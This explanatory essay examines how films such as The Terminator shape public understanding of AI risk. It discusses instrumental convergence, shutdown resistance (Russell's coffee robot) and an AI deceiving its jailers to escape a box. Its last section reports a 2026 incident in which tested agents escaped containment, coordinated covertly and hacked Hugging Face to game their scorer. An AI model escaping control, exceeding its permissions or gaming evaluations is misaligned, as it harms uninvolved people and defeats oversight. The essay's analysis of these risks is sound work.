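# Explaining AI risk through science fiction: what familiar films help people understand and what they get wrong

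## Why AI risk is explained through films, and what an analogy does

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control of the future from humans. Researchers, journalists and campaigners who explain it to the public often start with a science-fiction film, because most listeners first met the idea in one. The film is usually *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate the human race. *AI might be watching you* (Coyle and Bahr, 2026) calls it perhaps the preeminent film vision of a world heading for AI rule. David Pogue opened CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (September 2026) by recalling one of science fiction's oldest plots, and Hürriyet Daily News' *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears* used the name "Skynet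 Day" for a real break-in by AI agents in July 2026.

People who say they work on AI safety are sometimes asked "you mean like *The Terminator*?", and writers have defended answering yes, no and partly. In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked a fellow journalist, Kelsey Piper, whether that was for real. Piper replied that AI risk does not look much like *Terminator*, and that outlandish science fiction had damaged work on the problem. A year later skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, answered the same question "Yes. That is for real", time travel excepted. Yglesias then took the middle position in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, where an imaginary safety researcher answers "Basically!" and then explains which part of the film to keep (a defence system that ends up treating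 humanity as the threat) and which to drop (androids with shotguns).

### The argument the film stands in for

The short case for taking catastrophic AI risk seriously, roughly as skluug puts it, is that people may eventually build AI more powerful than humans, and that this AI may not share human goals. If both happen, the future depends on what the AI pursues, and people may be unable to correct it. Neither requires the AI to have a robot body, feel hatred or suddenly become conscious.

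Both steps are only possibilities, and experts disagree about how likely they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, calls the danger "loss of control", meaning that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The report adds a condition missing from the two steps, which is that people must also deploy the system somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised the worry before most of the films were made.

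Superintelligence, which belongs to the first step, means an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program on a phone beats every human player, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead at tasks such as scientific research, planning and persuasion.

The second step concerns misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users want it to pursue. A school that pays teachers by exam results may get teachers who drill students for the exam and neglect the rest of the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar result in an experiment where human feedback on an AI system's answers made the system better at convincing its evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. Misalignment can also arise when the stated goal is fine. Researchers trained an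 AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin.

A misplaced coin is harmless, so an account of AI risk has to explain how a wrong goal could lead to catastrophe. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same useful sub-goals. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world both start by saving money and looking after their health. For an AI system, the corresponding sub-goals include staying switched on and gaining resources, since a system that has been shut down can't achieve any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI set to make paperclips that uses up all the material on the planet. Butterick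 concludes in *Domination* that the AI needs no evil sentience to do this, and that the human error behind it is an ordinary one, an incomplete description of the task.

### Rogue AI in fiction

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and resists or escapes their control. Stories with this plot are much older than computers. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist makes a living creature, then refuses to build it a mate for fear that their descendants would endanger humankind. Samuel Butler applied the same fear to machines in an 1863 article and then in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants ban machinery before it can surpass them. Turing cited that novel in 1951 when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial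 servants rise up and kill most of humanity. By the 1940s Isaac Asimov had grown impatient with stories of robot rebellion and invented his Three Laws of Robotics to keep fictional robots under control. He later coined the phrase "Frankenstein complex" for the fear of mechanical men.

According to Mondello's *'Open the Pod Bay Door, HAL'*, film robots were mostly muscle until 1968, causing havoc but generally on someone else's orders. In that year's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, directed by Stanley Kubrick, the threat is instead HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer with a calm voice and a red lens. On the way to Jupiter, HAL learns by lip-reading that two astronauts plan to shut down some of its functions, so it sets one adrift and refuses to let the other back in. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence computer takes over the world. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager hacks into a military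 computer that cannot tell a game of nuclear war from the real thing. Skynet, introduced in *The Terminator* (1984), runs America's defences and launches the missiles when its operators try to shut it down. It later sends an android assassin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep human beings as a power source inside a simulated world.

These plots share an outcome but differ in almost everything an explanation would need. Čapek's robots act in anger, Colossus carries out its orders too literally, and the *WarGames* computer is confused. A listener therefore learns very little from "like in the films" until the speaker says which film, and which part of it.

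### Source, target and mapping

An analogy explains something unfamiliar, the target, through something familiar, the source. Here the target is AI risk and the source is a film. The mapping makes the analogy an explanation by listing which parts of the source correspond to which parts of the target and which correspond to nothing. *Colossus* is less famous than *The Terminator*, but its mapping is easy to write out.

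| In *Colossus* (source) | In AI risk (target) |
|---|---|
| A defence computer that exceeds its design | An AI system more powerful than the people around it |
| The instruction to prevent war | The goal as the makers stated it |
| Peace with human governments still in charge | The goal the makers had in mind |
| Deadly force against makers who try to regain control | A useful sub-goal: keeping the ability to act |
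| The Soviet twin computer with which it joins forces | Nothing |

A viewer who remembers the film already knows the left-hand column as a connected chain of causes, so the communicator only has to supply the right-hand column, which is quicker than building the chain from nothing. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) gives another reason to use comparisons. People hear both hopeful and grim stories about AI, and more information alone may not help them choose between these, but a comparison with something familiar might. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) reach a similar view in *Method, Mind, and Morality* by looking at frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that make some aspects stand out and suggest how to judge it. From interviews with AI professionals and millions of news articles and social media posts, they conclude that communicators can use mental models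 that people bring from outside AI. They also warn that nuance is hard to promote once people default to a particular frame.

The source in such an analogy is the film as the listener remembers it, which may differ greatly from the script. Yglesias has seen the first two *Terminator* films dozens of times and thinks of Skynet. He believes most people who saw them once, twenty years ago, think of a time-traveling android who gets into fights. Even professional writers recall the same film differently. Coyle and Bahr describe HAL as killing the astronauts maliciously, while Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* calls the same killings an act of self-preservation. Saying "like HAL" would therefore explain different things to people who hold these two readings.

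### Three mistakes a listener can make

A listener can carry over a feature of the film that doesn't belong in the analogy. Hardly anyone would take time travel for part of the warning, but features that look like causes, such as malice or the moment the machine becomes self-aware, can mislead people. A viewer who has learned that machines turn dangerous when they become conscious will find it reassuring to hear that a given system is not conscious, yet the machine in the paperclip story is dangerous without ever becoming conscious. The viewer has a misconception, which is a false belief that a person uses to reason with. Someone who simply doesn't know may ask for an answer, while a person with a misconception already has one.

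People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a real feature of AI risk because the film lacks it. *AI risk summary published in “The Conversation”* makes this complaint about Schwarzenegger's character, which is strong, armoured and implacable but lacks the one characteristic worth worrying about, extreme intelligence. A listener who pictures the danger as a gun battle may reasonably conclude that a good army would win. Films leave out extreme intelligence for the sake of the plot. As skluug remarks of *The Terminator*, there would be no movie if humans stood no chance. Bostrom calls the general tendency to favour scenarios that make a good plot "good story bias".

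Finally, a listener can dismiss the target because the source is silly. Piper feared this when she distanced AI risk from gun-toting robots. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale dangers, had a similar complaint. In Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, its team recalls that the Terminator turned up in every early article about its work on AI risk. Dismissing the risk for this reason is a mistake, because the absurdity of a leather-jacketed android has no bearing on either step of the argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, includes a more reasonable version of this dismissal. Two of its speakers argue that a century of robot-takeover fiction has taught people to see takeover as the logical next step, so public fear comes from culture rather than from an assessment of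 the danger. They may well be right about where the fear comes from, but that doesn't show how large the danger is, just as a swimmer's inflated fear of sharks after watching *Jaws* doesn't show that sharks never bite. Scientific American makes a stronger objection, that takeover scenarios misunderstand how AI works and distract from likelier harms. That objection is about AI itself, so the evidence it needs does not depend on the films.

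Each of the three answers to the party question avoids some of these mistakes but risks others. Answering "no" helps keep the listener from assuming that AI must be malicious, as in the film, or from laughing at the idea, but it also discards a chain of causes the listener already knew. Answering "yes" keeps that chain but relies on the listener to discard the parts of the film that don't apply. Answering "partly" and explaining which parts don't apply takes longer and works only if the speaker knows them.

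### Understanding, worry and support

The best answer depends on what the communicator wants to change, and studies measure at least three outcomes. Understanding is whether a person can explain the argument, for instance why a system without malice might resist being switched off. Worry is how likely or frightening the person finds the danger. Support is whether the person would back a particular policy, such as compulsory safety tests.

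People can understand the argument for AI risk without worrying about it, or worry without understanding it. The experts who disagree in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* know the argument, but some of them think the outcome implausible and so worry little. A filmgoer may lie awake over androids and understand little of the argument. People who do worry can also favor different policies. The heroine of *Terminator 2* sets out to destroy the research that leads to Skynet, while Yglesias, who also takes the danger seriously, argues that an American ban would only give China the lead and that the solution is technical work on safe AI.

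A good survey therefore asks about each kind of change separately, because a listener might raise their estimate of the risk and become less confident in that estimate on the same evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, which recorded how large the audience thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority they would give to reducing it. Those answers don't show whether a listener could repeat the argument to a friend.

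Findings about metaphor concern different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the researcher Mitchell's warning that phrases such as "AI thinks" can mislead the public and even scientists, and cites work in which metaphorical framing influenced people's policy preferences. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 people passages about AI with and without humanlike wording and found no substantial difference in how they saw the technology afterwards. A separate text that spelled out the dangers of AI did shift views. The experiment gives reason to doubt that a single loaded word does harm, but it measured perceptions, so it cannot rule out an effect on policy preferences. Reading one passage is also much less exposure than forty years of stories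 about Skynet.

A film can influence policy without teaching people much about AI. Coyle and Bahr recount that President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in the week of its release and asked military leaders how realistic it was. The military leaders concluded that it was not far-fetched, and early security rules for government computers followed. Those rules dealt with break-ins like that of the film's teenager, who hacks into a military computer, but not with the film's AI problem, a machine that cannot tell a game from a war.

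## The Terminator and the argument over whether AI risk resembles it

People were arguing about *The Terminator* long before Yglesias asked Piper about it. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that more than half the time he introduced the subject, the first reply was a film title or a mention of Asimov's robots. His standard answer was that he tried not to generalize from fictional evidence, by which he meant treating an invented event as a precedent. People who have seen *Terminator 2* know that the nuclear war it dates to 29 August 1997 never happened. Yet when someone mentions building a very smart AI, people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet.

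By 2018 Yudkowsky was plainly tired of the comparison. That year he talked to the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). Harris wanted to dispose of what he called a cartoon fear, that machines will spontaneously turn malicious and send armies of robots. Yudkowsky replied that people on all sides were annoyed that journalists put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible thinks computer chips will defy physics in order to start wishing people harm. He worried instead that if a safe version of a powerful AI takes two years longer to build than a careless one, the careless one will arrive first and there will be nothing to defend people from it.

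Piper took the same side in March 2021 on *An A.I. wrote this title*, an episode of the podcast The Weeds. The question in the episode's description is whether AI will be more like Skynet or Philip Morris, the cigarette company, and Piper thought Philip Morris was the better comparison. Piper found it ridiculous that robots in such science fiction develop "a deep loathing for humanity".

skluug's answer appeared in March 2022 under the title *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*. It accused people who deny the resemblance of misremembering the film and, less politely, of dishonesty. Yglesias, who had never been happy with Piper's reaction, used the post as the starting point for his own article in Slow Boring on 12 April. Readers on the forum were harder to please, and in a follow-up the post's author took back the charge of dishonesty as too idealistic.

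Both sides in this exchange mixed up three questions. The first is what happens in the film, which anyone can check by watching it. The second is whether a real AI would turn on people for Skynet's reasons, which the film can't answer. The third is whether mentioning the film helps persuade a listener, and both sides had little evidence on this beyond their own conversations.

### What happens in the film

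The loathing that Piper described is not in *The Terminator*, nor in the explanation of Skynet's attack in *Terminator 2*. In the first film, Kyle Reese, a fighter sent back from the future, says that the defence computers became "a new order of intelligence" and that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, an android reprogrammed by the human resistance says that Skynet learns at great speed and its operators "try to pull the plug". Skynet then fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

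skluug suspects the critics of thinking of *The Matrix*, where a machine does give a speech comparing humanity to a plague. Whatever the cause, the mistake is common among people who write about AI for a living. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report meant to clear up misconceptions for policymakers, calls Skynet malevolent. Dylan Matthews, in a Vox article arguing that an AI disaster won't look like the Terminator, described a Skynet that people had built on purpose to slaughter other people. A comment under skluug's post, evidently by Matthews, admits to not having seen the film in a while.

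So skluug is right about the script. But neither speech explains what Skynet wants, so it is unclear what people are a threat to. Yglesias supplies his own explanation in Slow Boring, writing that Skynet can't achieve its goals if it's dead. That is instrumental convergence, and it is a fair reading, but a viewer could just as well decide that Skynet has a survival instinct like an animal's.

The table compares the film with the argument for AI risk. "Correctly" means that a listener who carries the feature over from the film will believe something true about the argument, and "wrongly" means they will believe something false. "Not at all" means that listeners drop the feature on their own.

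| Feature of the film | Counterpart in the argument | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat | An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist people who could stop it | Correctly, if the speaker supplies the missing goal |
| Its makers connect it to everything and trust it to run things | People give an AI system the access it needs to do harm | Correctly |
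| The trouble starts when it suddenly becomes self-aware | An AI needs ability, not consciousness | Wrongly |
| A company builds it for the American military | Any developer could build it, and rivalry makes stopping hard | Correctly as to rivalry, wrongly if the listener thinks only armies are dangerous |
| Androids with guns | An AI needs no body | Wrongly |
| Time travel | Nothing | Not at all |
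| Humans hold out and fight back | A far more capable opponent might leave no fight to be had | Wrongly |
| One system does it all | One system in some accounts, many in others | Correctly for some accounts, wrongly for others |

Self-awareness is hard to remove from the Terminator story because the plot depends on it. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning, which makes its operators panic. Yudkowsky told Harris that the first AI with general abilities will come from a laboratory that set out to build it rather than wake up by accident, just as the first airplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap. But the older picture persists. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) says such films foresaw people driving technology forward until it becomes self-aware.

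Yglesias thinks the films are strongest when they deal with the military. He likes the third film for revealing that the heroine's attack on the research behind Skynet only delayed its creation, because rival armies would not stop such work. Other science fiction offers easier solutions, such as William Gibson's Turing Police, who enforce a rule against creating general AI. Yudkowsky fears a similar problem outside the military, in which a careless team finishes two years early.

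The idea of a fair fight is probably what misleads people most. On an earlier episode of Harris's podcast, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had said that if an AI misbehaved, he would unplug it or shoot it with a shotgun. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky asks what Tyson would do if he were locked in a box and somebody less clever were pointing a gun at him. He would seem friendly and helpful, rather than make threats, until somebody opened the box. A conman lies because he wants people's money, not because he especially loves lying, and an AI with a goal its makers dislike could have the same kind of reason to deceive them.

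Yudkowsky once acted out how an AI might talk its way out of confinement. A man on a mailing list had insisted that he would never let an AI out of a sealed computer. Yudkowsky played the AI over text chat for a couple of hours, and the man let him out, even though he would have won $10 by refusing. The person who ran the list was sure he could not be persuaded, so Yudkowsky repeated the game with him for $20 and got out again. The players had agreed never to reveal what Yudkowsky said, so nobody can check how he did it, and two volunteers with a few dollars at stake are weak evidence about how trained guards would behave. But the story shows an opponent winning by talking, which *The Terminator* does not.

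skluug accepts that the film mostly leaves superintelligence out, and concludes that AI risk should then count as worse than *The Terminator* rather than unlike it. That is logical enough, though it asks a listener to start from a gun battle and imagine the same thing without the battle. One reader complained that the films spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes they spend on it.

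The last row of the table reflects a division among people who worry about AI. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have described a single system that quickly becomes able to endanger everyone, which is roughly Skynet. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has described slower disasters, including one in which society comes to rely on many AI systems that seek influence, and breaks down when they fail. Matthews used Christiano's scenarios to argue that a real disaster would look little like the film. But he took "influence" to mean persuading people, and Christiano later wrote that he had meant control over resources of all kinds, with control of the military as a central example. The violent version of Christiano's scenario is therefore closer to *The Terminator* than Matthews's article suggested.

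### Whether a machine would fight back

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in Scientific American in September 2019 that the plot of The Terminator is no reason to worry about AI. They said people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Among violent primates, cleverness helped an individual rise in the group and have offspring. Orangutans are clever too, but they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance at all. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for a machine to have one. They see intelligence as a means of reaching goals that people choose.

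When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, several well-known researchers replied, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a probability *p* that a person switches the robot off on the way. If the robot ignores the person, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it can first press a button that disables the person, its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button is therefore the better plan however small *p* is, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

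Zador replied that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. The model can easily include retaliation as a probability *c* that someone stops the robot anyway after it presses the button. Pressing is then better only when *c* is smaller than *p*. Zador believed that *c* would almost never be smaller, and that an all-powerful robot could simply shield its off switch. Russell answered that he had only solved the problem as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

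Russell's model refutes the claim that a machine needs an evolved instinct before it can have a reason to resist. It can't show how often resistance would benefit a machine in the real world, where people do retaliate, though retaliation is less of a threat to a more capable machine.

LeCun's arguments in the thread were better than the article's. He said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people are smart enough to build a superintelligence and stupid enough to give it a moronic goal with no safeguards. He thought this would be like building cars without brakes. He also thought engineers could add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved, and that a second AI built only to stop the first would beat it. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his own case,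 since a large company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example supports them both. Facebook chose a bad objective, but it was able to change it because the system had no way of preventing that.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, said the dispute was about whether people can close the gap between the goals they want and the goals a machine ends up with. He wasn't sure they could, though he thought it reasonable to hope so. He also suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and that Russell would not, which would make part of the disagreement about how much risk to accept. LeCun's view has not changed much. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports him saying that future systems will have built-in guardrails that make them safe by construction, and that their risks will be like those of air travel.

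The wider dispute was still going in autumn 2026. Alexander (2026) replied to the psychologist Steven Pinker's reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

The coffee robot shows why someone explaining AI risk needs to supply Skynet's missing goal. A listener who thinks Skynet has an instinct to survive will rightly find Zador and LeCun's article convincing, because it is a good argument against that idea. It is enough to add that Skynet was told to defend the country and can't do that if someone switches it off.

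### The case against mentioning it

Piper's fear of ridicule has some support, because a film title makes a warning easy to dismiss. When a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied with *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). But one of skluug's readers, who had explained AI risk to many people, reported that the comparison rarely made the risk seem less plausible to them. In his experience, most people easily set aside the time travel and the androids, especially if he pointed out the differences at once, and the film made the danger feel real rather than like a curious thought experiment. Both he and Piper are describing their impressions of their own audiences.

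Eden complains about critics who attack films instead of the serious hypotheses about AI risk, and who sometimes attribute a film's plot to authors who have taken care to disown it. Yglesias found an example in a BBC article that reassured readers partly by saying that AI was a long way from controlling a body. He writes in Slow Boring that Skynet's worst act is launching missiles, which a computer can obviously do without a body.

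Keeping quiet about the film would not necessarily help, because it comes up whether or not the speaker mentions it. Yudkowsky had been refusing the comparison for over ten years when he complained that the Terminator was on every article. Eden notes that the confusion persisted despite numerous headlines debunking it.

Yudkowsky's objection about false detail is more fundamental, because it would apply even to a film that everybody admired. A forecaster can say "I don't know" or give three possibilities with a probability for each, but in a film the machines must attack in one particular way. Each added detail makes the story less likely. If a story has three independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is one in eight. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one very detailed possibility out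 of an enormous number, without any evidence that it deserves the attention. The question also directs attention to who would win a war between humans and machines, and away from how the machines got their goals.

An obvious objection is that nobody is offering the film as evidence. Yudkowsky expected this and replied that the film still influences people, because it comes to mind easily and they then reason from it as if from a historical case. To show how strong the effect might be, he cited research in which priming people with a glimpse of a single word shifted their estimates of probability, and he asked how much havoc a two-hour film might cause. The question is fair, but the effect of single words on laboratory judgments tells us very little about what people believe decades after seeing *The Terminator*.

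Another critic on the same forum as skluug objects to nearly all AI analogies because people choose them to give the impression they want. Someone who compares AI to a baby chimpanzee that may one day tear your face off could have compared it to a golden retriever instead. The same objection applies to the *Terminator* films. The hero of the second one is a machine that people have reprogrammed to be good, and an optimist could base an analogy on him. Since analogies can be chosen to support either side, a film can help explain the argument for AI risk but doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it.

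### The case for mentioning it

skluug's charge of dishonesty was too strong, as the follow-up admitted. Whether one thing is "like" another is partly a matter of taste, and a speaker with thirty seconds may honestly prefer to stress the differences. But the post contains a practical version of the same point that survives. If a speaker announces that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines that become more powerful than people and wipe them out, the audience will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. Denying the resemblance doesn't make the claim sound less crazy either, since a large part of what people find crazy in the film is that an AI exterminates humanity.

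Denying the resemblance to The Terminator can also leave people with no picture of the risk. Piper's comparison to Philip Morris is respectable, but it's unclear what an AI like Philip Morris would look like or whether it would be a big deal. The comparison suggests a harmful product and a company that profits from it, not a product with aims of its own. Skynet, even with its androids, better illustrates the particular danger that skluug had in mind.

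Yglesias also argues that AI researchers who are worried should embrace the *Terminator* films because the unworried ones dislike them. I doubt this will persuade many readers, since the unworried researchers complain that the films cause misplaced fear, and a film can easily frighten people without explaining anything. His suggestion about Asimov is more useful, because people who know a film can learn something from having it corrected. He would like a hit film of *The Caves of Steel*, a detective novel that features the Three Laws of Robotics, so that journalists could write articles about why the laws wouldn't work. Yudkowsky had given one reason in 2018. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and there is always some tiny chance of harm somewhere, so a robot that took the law literally would never get round to obeying an order.

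Daniel Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* responds to a cryptographer who asked whether half the AI safety community had simply seen *Terminator* too many times. Drezner, who has taught and written about using popular culture to explain real problems, explains that people judge an unfamiliar danger by whatever examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. There are real examples of plagues but hardly any of a new technology that ends the world, and the best comparison Drezner has seen for AI is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Experts have the same problem, and the investor Ian Hogarth brought up *Jurassic Park* when he warned about AI in the *Financial Times*. Drezner is surprised only that people don't fall back on *The Terminator* more often.

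This is the mental habit that Yudkowsky complained of in 2007, described by someone who doesn't expect it to go away. The habit explains why films come up, but it doesn't quite justify using them. Still, if listeners will think of a film anyway, a speaker can only choose whether to discuss it.

### Who is listening

The most useful objection to skluug's post was that it had ignored the audience. One reader pointed out that much persuasion happens while a busy person is still deciding whether an idea deserves ten minutes. Machine-learning engineers and government officials have jobs that reward practical interests, and many were already skeptical. To them, "like *The Terminator*" may be a reason to stop listening. Members of the public may be more likely to get bored if they hear only that AI risk isn't like the film. The reader thought the engineers and officials mattered more, so the advice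 to stop denying the resemblance was too broad.

The post's author replied in the follow-up that who needs convincing depends on who has to pay. If AI companies, charities and universities can solve misalignment by themselves, only specialists need convincing. If it takes public money on the scale of green-energy subsidies or the Apollo program, voters have to want it, and they need an explanation they can follow. The author conceded that the public took up climate change after experts had agreed about it, whereas experts did not agree about AI. But a short explanation that everyone recognizes could also help specialists, some of whom may avoid the field because it would sound strange to their family and friends.

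Since then some campaigners have turned to the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to convince elite institutions, whereas safety advocates now make social videos and pay popular creators. An episode of the science show *SciShow* sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI had 1.8 million views. At that scale a speaker can't tailor the message to each audience, because engineers and officials watch YouTube too.

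Reaching a large audience also doesn't guarantee that extinction is the right thing to lead with. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people avoid reminders of their own death and struggle to engage with information that has no personal reference point. Skynet is a reminder of death, though a familiar one for many people. skluug, by contrast, wants to use the film because it conveys how much is at stake, and hopes it might do for AI what the asteroid films of 1998 supposedly did for asteroid defence.

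An idea can persuade people whether or not it is true. The technology writer Brian Merchant is sure that AI will not exterminate the human race, but in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) he thinks the idea may help the movement against big technology companies, whose actual conduct he considers bad enough already. Someone who agreed with him on both points could welcome Terminator pictures in newspapers without believing what they depict, while someone who shared Yudkowsky's fears could want them removed.

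One of skluug's readers suggested having marketing firms test different messages on focus groups. Another doubted this was necessary, arguing that the people worth reaching were fairly smart and would say in the comments if an argument made no sense to them.

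## “Skynet Day”, a film name for the OpenAI agents' attack of July 2026

People had argued about *The Terminator* for nearly twenty years without a real event to compare it with. Then, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the computers meant to contain them and broke into another company. An Associated Press story called the episode "Skynet Day", after the AI in the films.

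An agent is an AI system that works through a long task on its own, running programs and reading the results. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skill with ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone and without the internet. It had also reduced the usual safeguards to see how well the models could hack.

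Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. One left a request for help in a shared store of software packages, others found it, and agents began using the store as a message board. Agents then found a way onto the internet, where one came across login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few days, agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and some private data.

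The fullest account of why the agents attacked is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote out. Three people couldn't read all of this, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admit are often unreliable. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

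### The name and the wrong date

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face blamed the attack on an autonomous system of AI agents and said that the model behind it was still unknown. One reader commented that this was "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another corrected it to *Terminator 3*. The correction was apt, since in the third film Skynet spreads through ordinary networked computers. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. Nusca (2026) reported the news before dawn on 22 July in *OpenAI*, a newsletter for Fortune.

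The nickname "Skynet Day" appeared at the end of that week. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, Fortune's version of the Associated Press story, called it the new shorthand for 22 July 2026. The name was probably not that established, because the other outlets that used it, including Hürriyet Daily News, seem to have taken it from this story.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
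|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent asks for help and the message board starts |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |
| 22 July | "Skynet Day" |
| 26 July | The Associated Press story with the nickname appears |
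| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their investigations |

"Skynet Day" is the day after an announcement, which the Associated Press story doesn't make clear. The story describes 22 July as the day when AI frightened people everywhere by doing things its makers had not foreseen. People may well have been frightened that day, but the attack on Hugging Face was already over.

At least two later summaries mistook the date of the nickname for the date of the attack. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of harm done by AI. Its entry *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* includes a summary, marked as AI-generated, that dates both the escape and the hacking to 22 July. *Abc7 AI Breakout Event on 'Skynet Day' Raises Global Alarm*, from the security news digest ThreatCluster, gives the same date, which is eleven days late. The error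 makes the OECD's record unreliable for checking how quickly the companies disclosed the attack, because it places the attack six days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The nickname is the most likely cause of the error. Both summaries have it in their titles, and a reader who knows the films would expect "Skynet Day" to be the day of the attack, because Skynet launches its missiles on Judgment Day in *Terminator 2*. But the Associated Press's loosely worded sentence might have misled a summarizer even without the name. Reuters reporters got the dates right. In a passage that Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes, they dated the start of the escape to 9 July and the attack to 11 July.

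### What "Skynet" got right

The name did convey the central fact that rogue AI systems did something nobody had authorised, to people who had no part in the test. Many of the agents recognised this. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized", and then returned to its goal. METR found that of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack started, more than nine in ten quickly joined in.

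"Skynet" also suggests a machine that gathers power to achieve a goal, and the agents did some of that. According to OpenAI, some of them stopped seeking what would help with their own task and instead sought passwords, information and access that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, since control of more computers helps with goals as different as defending a country and passing a hacking test.

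The agents' goal would make a poor film. OpenAI said in July that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR found that most were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. They had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, so they already had their answers. But they had read the research paper behind the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got each flag and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags and passed without spending days attacking a company.

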